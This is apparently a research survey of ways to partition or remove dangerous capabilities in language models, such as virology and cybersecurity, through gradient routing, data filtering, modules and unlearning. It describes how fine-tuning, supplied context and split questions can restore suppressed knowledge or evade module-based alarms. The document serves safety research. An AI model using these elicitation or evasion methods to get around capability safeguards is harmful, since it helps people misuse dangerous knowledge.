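Losses are hard to compare across domains and model sizes, because an early improvement takes much less training than an equally large one later on. Roland and colleagues therefore convert them into compute ratios. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on each domain about 100 times along the way. They fit a curve to these losses and use it to find the training step s at which the ordinary model reached the tested model's loss. The compute ratio is

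s for the tested model / s for the finished ordinary model

Suppose the ordinary model's virology loss after s steps is 30/s^0.25. If it trains for 10,000 steps, its final loss is 30/10 = 3. If the tested model's virology loss is 3.2, the ordinary model reached that loss after (30/3.2)⁴, or about 7,725 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.77. The losses differ by only 7%, but the ordinary model needed nearly a quarter of its training to go from 3.2 to 3.

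An ideal partition would score at least 1 on permitted domains and 0 on restricted ones, but even a model never trained on a domain scores well above 0 on it. Most words in a virology paper are ordinary English or general scientific vocabulary, which the model learns from other texts. Roland and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about a herpes virus that "is characterized by expression of one viral RNA". When they removed virology, the loss rose mainly on specialised words, such as "viral" and "expression", and hardly changed on the rest.

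A ratio of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that 77% of a virologist's skill remains. It is more useful to compare a model's ratio on a removed domain with the ratio of a filtered model of the same size. But this comparison can't show that either model is safe, because a model could learn something dangerous from general texts.

### Children's stories and real domains

Roland and colleagues' first test used the same roughly two million children's stories as their DEMix comparison. They gave each of the four restricted topics its own module in a 26-million-parameter model, then compared this model with a separate filtered model trained for each profile. They also tested LoRA adapters added to a model that had not been trained on the four topics.

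| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

GRAM matched filtering within the margin of error. The adapters had the lowest score on removed topics, but they were much worse at general stories, so their low score is probably due in part to a weaker model.

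One prompt describes a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien when the "Alien Encounters" module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The model could still write a coherent story without the module, but the sound no longer came from a spaceship.

Both probabilities affected results on the same stories. When p_as was 0, so that restricted topics never updated the core, GRAM scored 0.88 on permitted topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When p_as was 1, so that restricted topics always updated the core, these scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89. The remaining gap is further evidence of absorption. For p_cr, intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1. At 0, switching on a module lowered the score on general stories from 0.98 to 0.87. At 1, the core came to depend on the modules and scored only 0.79 without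 them.

Roland and colleagues also increased the number of restricted topics from four to 20, while keeping their combined share of the training text at 20%. Scores stayed around 0.9 for permitted topics and between 0.65 and 0.74 for removed ones. This is encouraging for a provider with many roles, though 20 kinds of children's story are easier to handle than 20 scientific fields.

The 800-million-parameter model was a more realistic test. Roland and colleagues trained it on web pages, code and general scientific papers, with a small share of text from each restricted domain. They included general papers in the core so that it would learn the format of a scientific paper and the modules would mainly hold the subject matter.

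GRAM again came close to filtering on general text, permitted domains and removed domains. With the virology module on, GRAM reached a ratio of about 0.98 on virology, compared with about 0.95 for a LoRA adapter of the same size. The adapters removed domains about as well as GRAM did. If the labels are complete and each user needs only one restricted domain, adapters are simpler and seem to work just as well.

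### When half the labels are missing

The two methods separated when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. They used a smaller model, with 400 million parameters, and treated unlabeled text as general text for both filtering and LoRA. For GRAM, they switched on every module and let all the parameters learn from it.

| Method, with half the labels | General text | Removed domains |
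|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | not stated | 0.85 |

Filtering failed because the filtered model learned virology from the papers that had lost their labels. In GRAM, much of that knowledge presumably went into the virology module, which Roland and colleagues then switched off. They attribute GRAM's advantage over filtering to absorption but have not tested this explanation directly.

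This is the strongest reason to prefer GRAM to filtering, since no provider can expect to label trillions of tokens perfectly. However, the experiment covered only the version with every module off, so it doesn't show how well a laboratory's virology module would work after this kind of training. It also required shrinking the modules to an eighth of their usual size.

The missing labels were also easier to handle than real ones would be, because Roland and colleagues removed labels regardless of what the texts said, so the labeled virology papers resembled the unlabeled ones. A real classifier tends to miss unusual texts, such as a laboratory technique in a veterinary manual or a discussion of viruses on a cooking forum. These may differ too much from the labeled papers for the virology module to absorb them. Roland and colleagues list label errors of this kind among their questions for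 future study.

### Several modules at once

GRAM's restricted modules worked well together, although training never turned on more than one at a time except in the missing-label test. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four, the virology ratio stayed about the same as with the virology module alone. When they added four LoRA adapters together, the model got worse in every category, including general text. Fleshman and colleagues found something similar when they combined two adapters.

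Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for the difference, but it doesn't seem to come from the type of module. In a model with 100 million parameters, they trained LoRA adapters with GRAM's scheme and small feed-forward networks with the adapters' usual scheme. The results depended on the training scheme and hardly at all on the module.

Roland and colleagues report results for only six of the 16 possible profiles: the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four modules. The consultant who needs virology and cybersecurity would use one of the other ten. The result with all four modules suggests her profile would work, but a provider should test it before offering it.

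A provider can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number t between 0 and 1. As t rose, the model got steadily better at the module's domain, and its score on general text didn't change. But t scales the whole module's contribution and can't select which facts are available, so a student who should see basic virology but no dangerous protocols would get a weaker version of both. To create access levels like Wybitul's within virology, the provider would need separate modules for basic and advanced material.

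### Does the separation survive in larger models?

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the data in proportion. The largest model saw about 99 billion tokens of general text. They compared GRAM with adapters and filtering in one profile, which kept virology and removed the other three domains.

With all three methods, the ratios for general text and virology stayed high, while the ratio for removed domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general language from any text, so missing a domain makes little difference, whereas a large model has already learned most of the general language and gains more from the domain's own facts.

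The falling ratio could give a provider too much confidence, because it compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones. Someone trying to misuse a model benefits from what it can do, even if an unrestricted version could do much more.

The 5-billion-parameter model did better on virology than the trend predicted, which Roland and colleagues regard as an anomaly. When they trained the smaller GRAM models, the way they combined gradients from several batches weakened what the modules learned. They compensated by showing those models the restricted texts three or four times as often. For the largest model, they fixed the gradient problem but forgot to reduce the repetition. A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. The fix alone raised the ratio for permitted domains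 from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio for removed domains.

The anomaly makes GRAM look better at keeping virology than it probably is, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the removal results. The larger problem is that Roland and colleagues trained each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### One training run for 16 profiles

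Offering every combination of four restricted domains would take 16 training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM on slightly less text so that its total compute matched an ordinary model's. They describe the saving as fivefold because they trained filtered models for only five profiles.

The modules also take up little space. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has about 49 million parameters, so all four make the stored model about a quarter larger. Sixteen separate models would have nearly 13 billion parameters in total. The public version runs only the core, and the virology laboratory's version is about 6% larger.

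However, the provider has to choose the domains before pretraining begins. If it decides a year later that some branch of chemistry is too dangerous for the public, the core will already have learned it. The provider can't remove that capability by adding a new module, though it could still train an adapter to add a new capability.

It must also build a more complicated training system that uses separate optimisers for the core and each module and controls which gradients reach which weights. Roland and colleagues concede that developers of leading models may prefer to avoid this.

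### From a text predictor to an assistant

The models in these experiments only predict text. To make an assistant, a developer would fine-tune the model to follow instructions and answer helpfully. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. If fine-tuning updated every parameter and the examples included expert answers about viruses, the core could learn what pretraining had kept out of it. The developer would probably have to label these examples and route their gradients as well.

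The tests also measured loss rather than success at dangerous tasks. This matters most for cybersecurity, where the restricted texts were academic papers on security, networking and operating systems. The core had still trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, so a high loss on those papers is weak evidence that it couldn't help someone exploit a software flaw. Shilov and colleagues didn't use tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP because their models were too small to give meaningful results.

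The largest model trained with GRAM is also far smaller than the models that companies sell. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and says it isn't sure it ever will. GRAM is a promising way to build a partitioned model, but no customer is using one.

### A mask for every source

GRAM needs a separate module for each domain, which would be impractical for a million documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method called NULLs that divides a model much more finely. The method's main purpose is to let developers remove a source, such as a copyrighted article, without retraining the model.

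Each feed-forward layer contains shared neurons, which are always on, and a large pool of "sink" neurons. Each source switches on its own small set of sinks, chosen by a random-number generator seeded with the source's name. The main experiment used a billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with each of about six million articles treated as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks.

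Two articles therefore share an average of 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 sinks in each layer. Each sink serves about 75,000 articles, but each article's combination of 100 sinks is almost certainly unique, so NULLs can distinguish millions of sources without adding neurons for each one.

NULLs doesn't block any gradients. Suppose only one article states that a bridge opened in 1931. The shared neurons receive an update for that fact, but updates from every other article interfere with it. The article's sinks get much less interference, so they learn the fact first and leave the shared neurons little to learn. A fact that appears in many articles keeps updating the shared neurons, so they eventually learn it.

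Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than it gave, on average, to several plausible wrong ones. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model mostly lost the facts found only in the original article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere. A model retrained without the article behaved similarly, and could still infer some of the facts it had never read.

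Conventional unlearning methods did worse on the same test, damaging facts from related articles about as quickly as they removed the target's facts.

This selectivity is ideal for removing one document, but it could prevent a provider from restricting a whole field. Thousands of papers explain how viruses enter cells, so if each paper is a source, that knowledge ends up in the shared neurons, where everyone can use it. NULLs could protect a laboratory's unpublished protocol, but to restrict virology, a provider would have to treat the whole field as one source. Ghosal and colleagues treated the Harry Potter books as a single source in another test, so larger groups are possible, but grouping papers by field would require domain labels, as GRAM does.

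NULLs also requires a way to choose which sinks to switch on for each question. In the tests, Ghosal and colleagues already knew which article contained the answer. A working system would have to find the relevant source first and then check whether the user may use it, much as a retrieval system does with documents.

### Using a module as an alarm

Wybitul, who helped develop gradient routing, proposes leaving restricted modules on for everyone and checking credentials when one becomes active. This has not been tested. Cloud and colleagues suggest a similar use for modules with known functions.

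The main attraction is that the software wouldn't have to infer the topic from the prompt's wording. A question in cipher might get past a filter, but the model would still need its virology knowledge to answer it, and the module's activity could reveal that the knowledge was being used. Users whose questions didn't need restricted knowledge wouldn't have to prove who they were.

This would be a behavioural restriction, though, because every user's request would run through the full model. The provider would also have to choose how much activity triggers a check. If the threshold were low, someone asking about a flu vaccine would need a credential. If it were high, an attacker could try to split a dangerous question into parts that each caused little activity.

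GRAM's modules may not work well as alarms without changes. Whenever a module is on, it adds to the output for every word, and the p_cr setting trains it on some general text. A soup recipe would therefore produce some activity in the virology module, and the provider would have to test whether virology text reliably produced more.

The alarm might be more useful for monitoring people who already have permission. The provider could keep the virology module off for the public, so that there was no public use to detect, and record when the laboratory's staff used it heavily. A sudden increase in use from one account could then be a sign that someone had stolen a password.

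## Is a switched-off capability gone or only hidden?

With its virology module switched off, GRAM predicts virology papers about as badly as a model that never trained on them. A provider would see this result if the capability were gone, but could also see it if the core still contained the knowledge but it was no longer being used.

### Why a low score isn't enough

Deleting part of a model can raise its loss for superficial reasons. Suppose a sentence about an infection should continue with "virus", and a model gives "virus" a probability of 8% and "bacterium" 2%. After a deletion, it gives them 0.08% and 0.02%. The loss on "virus" rises from about 2.5 to 7.1, but the model still gives the right word four times the probability of the wrong one. Someone could restore much of its performance just by raising the scores of all biological words.

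To rule this out, Shilov and colleagues trained a correction to each model's word scores before measuring its losses. They also found that deleting SGTM's biology part moderately raised the losses on many individual words in biology articles. A superficial change might instead have produced a few enormous losses and left the other words easy to predict.

Multiple-choice tests can also make a model appear to know more than it does. The biology questions in WMDP have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They trained their own models only until the unfiltered one passed 50%, so the ordinary score could hardly show whether a model knew the biology or was using this trick.

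They therefore made two stricter tests. One dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The other had 1,076 questions and scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options.

Even a rising score can be hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false documents about dangerous biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn later, but the models' scores often went up. If the documents were as false as intended, they couldn't have taught the models the right answers, so the researchers suspect that exposure to biological language helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests.

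### What elicitation measures

An elicitation test gives someone a fixed amount of data or computing power and measures how much of the missing capability they can recover. It also needs a comparison with a model that never had the capability, because fine-tuning can teach new knowledge as well as uncover old knowledge.

Suppose a model with its virology module switched off answers 40% of virology questions correctly, and 60% after fine-tuning on some papers. If a filtered model of the same size also goes from 40% to 60%, the papers can explain the whole gain. If the filtered model only reaches 45%, the other 15 points probably came from knowledge that was still in the first model.

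Roland and colleagues ran this kind of test on GRAM. In their experiments on real domains, they fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed domain, repeated the passages up to 200 times, and recorded the best result on unseen text. For the 800-million-parameter model, the passages contained about 1.3% as much text as the domain had contributed to pretraining.

A test like this can reveal a hidden capability but can't prove that none exists. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks set only a lower bound on what the worst attack could achieve. Anderson's panel made a similar point about tiger teams.

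### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. It would be the most convenient way to create capability profiles, since a provider could start with a finished model, but it often fails when tested with elicitation.

Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and hardly alters the capabilities themselves, so a little more fine-tuning can revive them. O'Brien and colleagues quote this explanation and report that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods for making models resist tampering within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often fewer.

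Roland and colleagues tested MaxEnt, a more recent method that trains a model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all the words that could come next in restricted texts, while still predicting other texts well. Fine-tuning the 800-million-parameter model on the 512 passages reversed most of the effect.

They give exact figures for the smaller models trained on children's stories, where the budget was 128 stories per removed topic and 75 training steps. The scores are compute ratios, and an ordinary model scores 1.0:

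| Method | Removed topics | After fine-tuning | Share of the gap to 1.0 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | about two fifths |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | about two fifths |
| LoRA adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | about a quarter |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | about nine tenths |

The filtered models had never seen the removed topics, so their improvement shows how much a model can learn from the fine-tuning stories alone. GRAM improved by almost exactly the same amount. MaxEnt had removed the least before fine-tuning, and afterwards it was within the margin of error of an ordinary model, so nearly all the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

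Circuit breaking, another approach, trains small adapters so that harmful text no longer produces the internal signals it used to. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests without fine-tuning, this worked about as well as filtering. But when they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. A customer who fine-tunes a circuit-broken model for a harmless purpose could therefore restore the capability by accident.

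### Does unlearning change the right weights?

Researchers usually can't check whether unlearning has changed the weights that hold the knowledge, because nobody knows which weights those are. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *LACUNA* by first putting the knowledge in known weights.

They took 1,200 profiles of fictional people from an existing dataset, with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, and divided them into six groups. They then further trained two existing models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on texts about these people. They used gradient masks like SGTM's so that the texts about each group updated only that group's 5% of the weights, chosen at random from most of the model. An unlearning method had to remove the details of people in three of the groups and preserve those of people in the other three.

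Boglioni and colleagues tested three methods. SimNPO, which they consider the best current gradient-based method, trains the model to avoid the answers it should forget. AlphaEdit and MemFlex first look for the parts of the model that seem to hold the knowledge, then edit those parts. For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that used a simple unlearning method but was given the correct weights and changed only those.

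Their precision score compares two weights picked at random, one that holds facts to be forgotten and one that doesn't. It is the probability that the method changed the first weight more, or in a way that looks more like unlearning. Random changes score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, the other two methods scored slightly lower, and the oracle scored 0.915.

However, SimNPO seemed to forget nearly as well as the oracle when judged by its answers. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on details of other invented people and asked about the forgotten ones up to 200 times. MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked the email addresses of a large share of the 100 people they were supposed to have forgotten. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest.

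This suggests that current methods can suppress a fact without finding where the model stores it. Precision and durability don't always go together, though. SimNPO had poor precision but resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and licence numbers, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex was applied. Changing weights other than those that store a fact may sometimes block access to it well enough to survive a modest attack.

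A field like virology would also be harder for a provider to locate than an email address, because it consists of many related facts and skills. The oracle worked only because Boglioni and colleagues had decided during training where the facts would go. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine it to particular parameters from the start, which is the idea behind SGTM and GRAM.

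### Filtering and a much larger budget

If a model never learns a domain, fine-tuning should have nothing to revive. *Deep Ignorance* is the most demanding test of this. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of words associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training documents. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

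On the test that scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on two passes through 24,453 documents about potentially dangerous biology, a total of about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training.

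This budget is nearly 600 times the half-million tokens that Roland and colleagues used for each domain. It is still affordable, since each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

O'Brien and colleagues think good training texts would be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. They cite the WMDP datasets and tests, which cost over $200,000 to create. That figure probably overstates an attacker's costs because it includes writing test questions. But WMDP is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and collecting truly dangerous material could require more expertise. The researchers say the relationship between the effort spent on such a collection and its effect on a model is not well understood.

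Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be toxic without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents. If they are right, a provider could filter virology out of a model but would still need other methods to control its behaviour.

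### Removable modules

Deleting a module should leave the rest of the model in much the same state as filtering would. Shilov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the models predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. For comparison, they also tested RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal signals when it processes restricted text.

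| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM with biology part deleted | 350 | 92 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |

The model that went through SGTM needed seven times as many steps to relearn biology as the one that went through RMU. Relearning it after SGTM took about two thirds as much biology text as the roughly 137 million tokens in the original training set. After RMU it took about a tenth as much, which is strong evidence that RMU had left most of the knowledge in place.

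SGTM's figure needs a small correction because the method also made the model slightly worse at everything else. Shilov and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match the SGTM model's general ability. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the SGTM model recovered biology at about the same rate as a model with only biology filtered out. This suggests that SGTM removed biology about as durably as filtering did, but not more durably.

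GRAM's results were similar at a larger scale. It stayed close to filtering after fine-tuning at all seven model sizes that Roland and colleagues trained, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered a lot of the removed domains in the small models, but as the models grew, the score after fine-tuning approached the score before it.

This trend depends partly on how the test worked. The test always used 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, but the larger models had trained on far more text. Those passages equaled about 22% of the 50-million-parameter model's training text from each restricted domain, but only about 0.2% of the 5-billion-parameter model's. The results are encouraging if an attacker has a fixed collection of papers, but they don't show that a large model would resist an attacker with a much larger collection.

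Elicitation also reveals a risk in the GRAM setting that controls how often restricted texts update the core. If they always update it, switching off a module lowers the score at first but mostly just hides the capability. On the children's stories, fine-tuning with this setting raised the score on removed topics from 0.89 to 0.97, almost as high as an ordinary model's. When restricted texts never updated the core, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.69 to 0.78.

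The number of modules also affects how well removal withstands fine-tuning. When Roland and colleagues increased the restricted topics from four to 20, scores on removed topics after fine-tuning rose as high as 0.84, compared with about 0.9 on permitted topics. If a provider had 20 restricted domains, a little fine-tuning might therefore erase much of the difference between the capabilities available to different customers.

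No comparable result exists for rank reduction, because Rauba and colleagues looked for suppressed knowledge only on the bracket task. A better test would permanently delete the unused rows and columns, fine-tune the remaining model on virology papers, and compare the result with a similar model that was never trained on virology.

### Which attackers do these tests cover?

Most of these results concern people who can fine-tune a model, so they are little evidence about customers who can only write prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested prompts separately and found that circuit breaking resisted prompts containing sample questions and answers better than filtering did, while filtering did better on average against program-generated attack text. Models with both defences resisted a wider range of attacks than models with only one.

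Unlearning can still be useful for a hosted model, despite its poor record under fine-tuning, because someone who can only send prompts can't run the training that would undo it. But the provider should treat unlearning as a restriction on behaviour, and shouldn't assume the capability is gone when deciding what else to allow.

The 512-passage test reasonably approximates a customer buying a small fine-tuning job. The provider can limit the size of such jobs and reject training texts about viruses. This screening won't reliably protect a model that has only gone through circuit breaking, because harmless Wikipedia articles were enough to undo the circuit breaking. To restore the capability in a filtered model or one with a deleted module, the customer has to supply virology texts, which the provider can look for.

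The 305-million-token test is the most relevant one for an adversary who holds the weights, but such an adversary could use more tokens. The test applies to GRAM only if the provider deleted the restricted module before releasing the model, since anyone with the complete file could switch the module back on.

### When the knowledge returns during use

Someone can also give a model the missing knowledge without changing its weights, by including it in the prompt or letting the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it.

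The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even then, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. But no model resisted fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable to supplied knowledge, and GRAM probably is too, since its core keeps the general ability to read and summarise.

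The test is easier than real misuse, because each question came with a short passage containing its answer. A model that can find a fact in an abstract may be unable to combine hundreds of papers into a workable plan. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a model with a search tool gives a malicious user limited help, because the user could run the same searches. This argument is convincing for looking up single facts, but less so for a model that can explain what it finds and correct the user's mistakes.

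A provider could use this weakness to control access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. The virology laboratory and the public could then use the same weights, though the laboratory would probably get weaker help than it would from a model trained on virology.

A future model might work out the missing knowledge for itself, which is a harder problem. A forum post in which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues present GRAM includes an exchange where a sceptic asks whether GRAM will still be useful once models can learn continually and re-derive whatever they lack. The reply is that the same question applies to filtering, and that both remain useful. The example given is a user who feeds an advanced model huge amounts of virology so that it can derive dangerous instructions. The developer of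 a hosted model could monitor that material and step in before the model answered. Even without monitoring, the user would have to supply perhaps millions of tokens for the model to process, which a model trained on virology wouldn't need.

The monitoring argument is good for hosted models, because a filter may recognise a stack of virology papers more easily than the purpose of one short question. But monitoring works only while the provider runs the model, and it relies on the filters that removing the capability was supposed to make less important. The cost argument also applies to open models, though it weakens as processing long prompts becomes cheaper.

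The reply covers only knowledge that a user supplies, not what a model could derive from its general training. Reasoning might fill many gaps between published results, though it can't replace every experiment, because some facts about a virus have to be measured. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no instruction training, and those in the GRAM experiments only predicted text, so neither project measured how much a strong reasoning model could reconstruct. To find out, a provider would have to give a model with the capability switched off and a filtered model the same budget for reading, reasoning and fine-tuning.

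## Which capabilities cannot be cleanly separated?

Filtering and removable modules work best when a developer can tell which texts teach a restricted capability and the rest of the model doesn't need them. Roland and colleagues warn that if a restricted capability overlaps heavily with one that users need, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly. Anthropic describes this as a deeper open problem for both filtering and GRAM.

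Capabilities can be hard to separate because harmless and harmful work need the same facts or the same skill, or because the network has stored unrelated things in the same parameters. Better training can largely fix shared storage, but it can't stop a fact from being useful for both kinds of work, and it does very little to separate the harmless and harmful uses of a shared skill.

### Facts with two uses

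Wybitul's question about which features antibodies recognise on a viral surface protein has the same correct answer for everyone. That list of features would help a vaccine designer choose what the vaccine should display, and would also help someone who wanted a virus to escape immunity choose what to change.

No training method can make a model's weights store that list for only one purpose. GRAM can put it in the virology module, but the module's switch then controls both uses together. Members of the public can't use the list for anything when the module is off, but a dishonest employee of the virology laboratory can use it for harm when the module is on.

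Restricting access by role still works here, since the laboratory needs the list and most of the public doesn't. However, it also denies the list to people who have a harmless reason to ask but no credential, such as students and science journalists.

A provider can disrupt less legitimate work by restricting only the riskiest pieces of knowledge, as Wybitul proposes, but he accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that are essential for harmless work. For example, if vaccine makers routinely grow, purify and measure a virus, withholding knowledge of any of these steps would hinder many legitimate users.

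### Skills with two uses

Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a username and copies in whatever the user types, without checking its length. A 100-byte name then overwrites the next 36 bytes of memory. A defender who notices the missing check will add it, while an attacker will try to choose those 36 bytes so that the program does something its owner didn't intend. The attacker has more work to do, but both began by finding the same flaw in the same way.

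Details of a particular virus come mostly from a limited set of papers, which a developer can label. But a model can learn to notice a missing length check from ordinary programming texts, because they teach it to work out what each line of code will do. Leaving out security papers would remove known attack techniques and past cases from what the model learns. To remove the ability to notice such flaws, the developer would probably have to make the model worse at programming, a skill many customers pay for.

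### Unrelated features in the same neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons. Researchers who study the insides of networks call this superposition. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

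The next layer scores each feature by multiplying each signal by the corresponding number in that feature's pattern and adding the results. A recipe produces the signals −0.5 and 0.87. Its cooking score is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1, while its virus and football scores are each about −0.5. If the layer ignores negative scores, only the score for cooking, the correct topic, remains.

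This works as long as few texts involve more than one of the features, because features interfere when they occur together. An article about viruses in undercooked shellfish, for example, would produce the combined signals 0.5 and 0.87, and viruses and cooking would both score only about 0.5.

If the provider deletes neuron 1 to remove viruses, the virus score drops to 0, but a recipe's cooking score also drops from 1 to about 0.75, and the football score of text about football drops by the same amount. Deleting neuron 2 would leave the virus score unchanged, but a recipe would score 0.25 for both cooking and football, so the next layer couldn't distinguish the two topics.

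With a third neuron, the developer could reserve one for viruses and leave the other two for cooking and football. SGTM and GRAM similarly set aside parameters for labeled texts, on a larger scale. Better training can therefore prevent much of this kind of entanglement if the developer chooses the domains in advance and adds some parameters. To separate the domains in a finished model, the developer would first have to find the patterns, which may be spread over thousands of neurons.

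Data filtering also helps distinguish superposition from real overlap. A model that never trained on virology papers has no features learned from them that could share neurons with its medical features. If it is worse at medicine than an ordinary model, the ordinary model must have learned something from those papers that it needs for medicine.

### What removal costs neighbouring subjects

Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia models come closest to this test. Leaving biology articles out of training only slightly worsened performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment, so the model had learned most of what it needed for those subjects from other articles. Deleting SGTM's biology part worsened performance on them much more, possibly because absorption had drawn some medical knowledge into that part too.

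Average scores can hide this kind of damage. Suppose immunology makes up 1% of a model's general text, and removing virology makes the model 30% worse at it. The general score would fall by about 0.3%, which most experiments couldn't distinguish from chance. GRAM's core did well on general text, but the public version could be much worse at immunology than that average suggests. To find out, a provider would need to separately test the subjects closest to each restricted domain.

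Because domains overlap, a model can also keep some ability in a restricted domain after that domain's texts are filtered out. If a filtered model does well on a topic it never trained on, it must have learned the relevant patterns from other texts. When Roland and colleagues kept stories about alien encounters and filtered out three other restricted topics, the model had a compute ratio of 0.65 on stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics. The average for removed topics across all their filtered models was 0.78, so some topics must have overlapped more with the remaining stories than deadlines did.

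Restricted domains may also overlap with each other. GRAM trains on all of them, while each filtered model in the comparison trained on at most one. Roland and colleagues think that knowledge passing between domains improved GRAM's results on the domains a user was allowed to access. If so, part of what helps the virology laboratory came from texts about cybersecurity or nuclear physics and is now in weights that all users share. This is useful when the shared part is a general scientific skill, but it means that the modules don't hold everything the model learned from the restricted texts.

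Developers also disagree about where one capability ends and another begins. Wybitul cites unlearning research that found capabilities hard to define, hard to remove without side effects and hard to trace to particular training data. A provider must decide how much of immunology counts as medicine and how much as virology before it can measure damage to a model's medical capabilities.

### A theorem about least privilege

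These experiments can't show whether a separation is impossible in principle or only hard with current methods. The nearest formal result is in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024), which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's least-privilege principle to the data that people send to a machine-learning service.

Suppose a user wants a service to judge whether a photo shows a smile. The user's device sends a representation, Z, instead of the photo, X. Z is a list of numbers that a network computes from the photo. The service should be able to predict the label, Y ("smiling" or "not smiling"), from Z and learn as little else as possible.

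The label itself may give something away. In the collection of face photos that Stadler and colleagues used, the label "attractive" is correlated with the person's apparent gender, so a service that learns one also learns a little about the other. They call this fundamental leakage. It is unavoidable if the service is to do its job, so their least-privilege condition limits only what the representation adds to it. For every attribute S, the condition requires

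Pr[guess S correctly from Z and Y] / Pr[guess S correctly from Y alone] ≤ 2^γ

Each probability assumes the best possible guess. If γ is 0, the representation reveals nothing beyond the label. If γ is 1, the representation can at most double the chance of guessing any attribute correctly.

They measure the representation's usefulness in the same way:

utility = log₂( Pr[guess Y correctly from Z] / Pr[guess Y correctly without Z] )

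Theorem 2 assumes that every photo has some chance of receiving each possible label. This is realistic for subjective labels such as "smiling", because people disagree about them. Under this assumption, no representation can both satisfy the condition for a given γ and have a utility greater than γ. The result doesn't depend on the network's design or training, and it also holds if utility is measured as mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another.

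For example, suppose the representation raises the accuracy of guessing the label from 50% to 80%. Its utility is log₂(0.8/0.5) = log₂ 1.6, or about 0.68 bits. For at least one other attribute, the chance of guessing correctly must then be at least 1.6 times what it was from the label alone.

In a simple example, half the photos in a set show a smile, and people label each photo correctly 80% of the time. A representation that encodes exactly whether each photo shows a smile raises the accuracy of guessing the label from 50% to 80%. But anyone who has both the label and the representation can also tell when the label is wrong.

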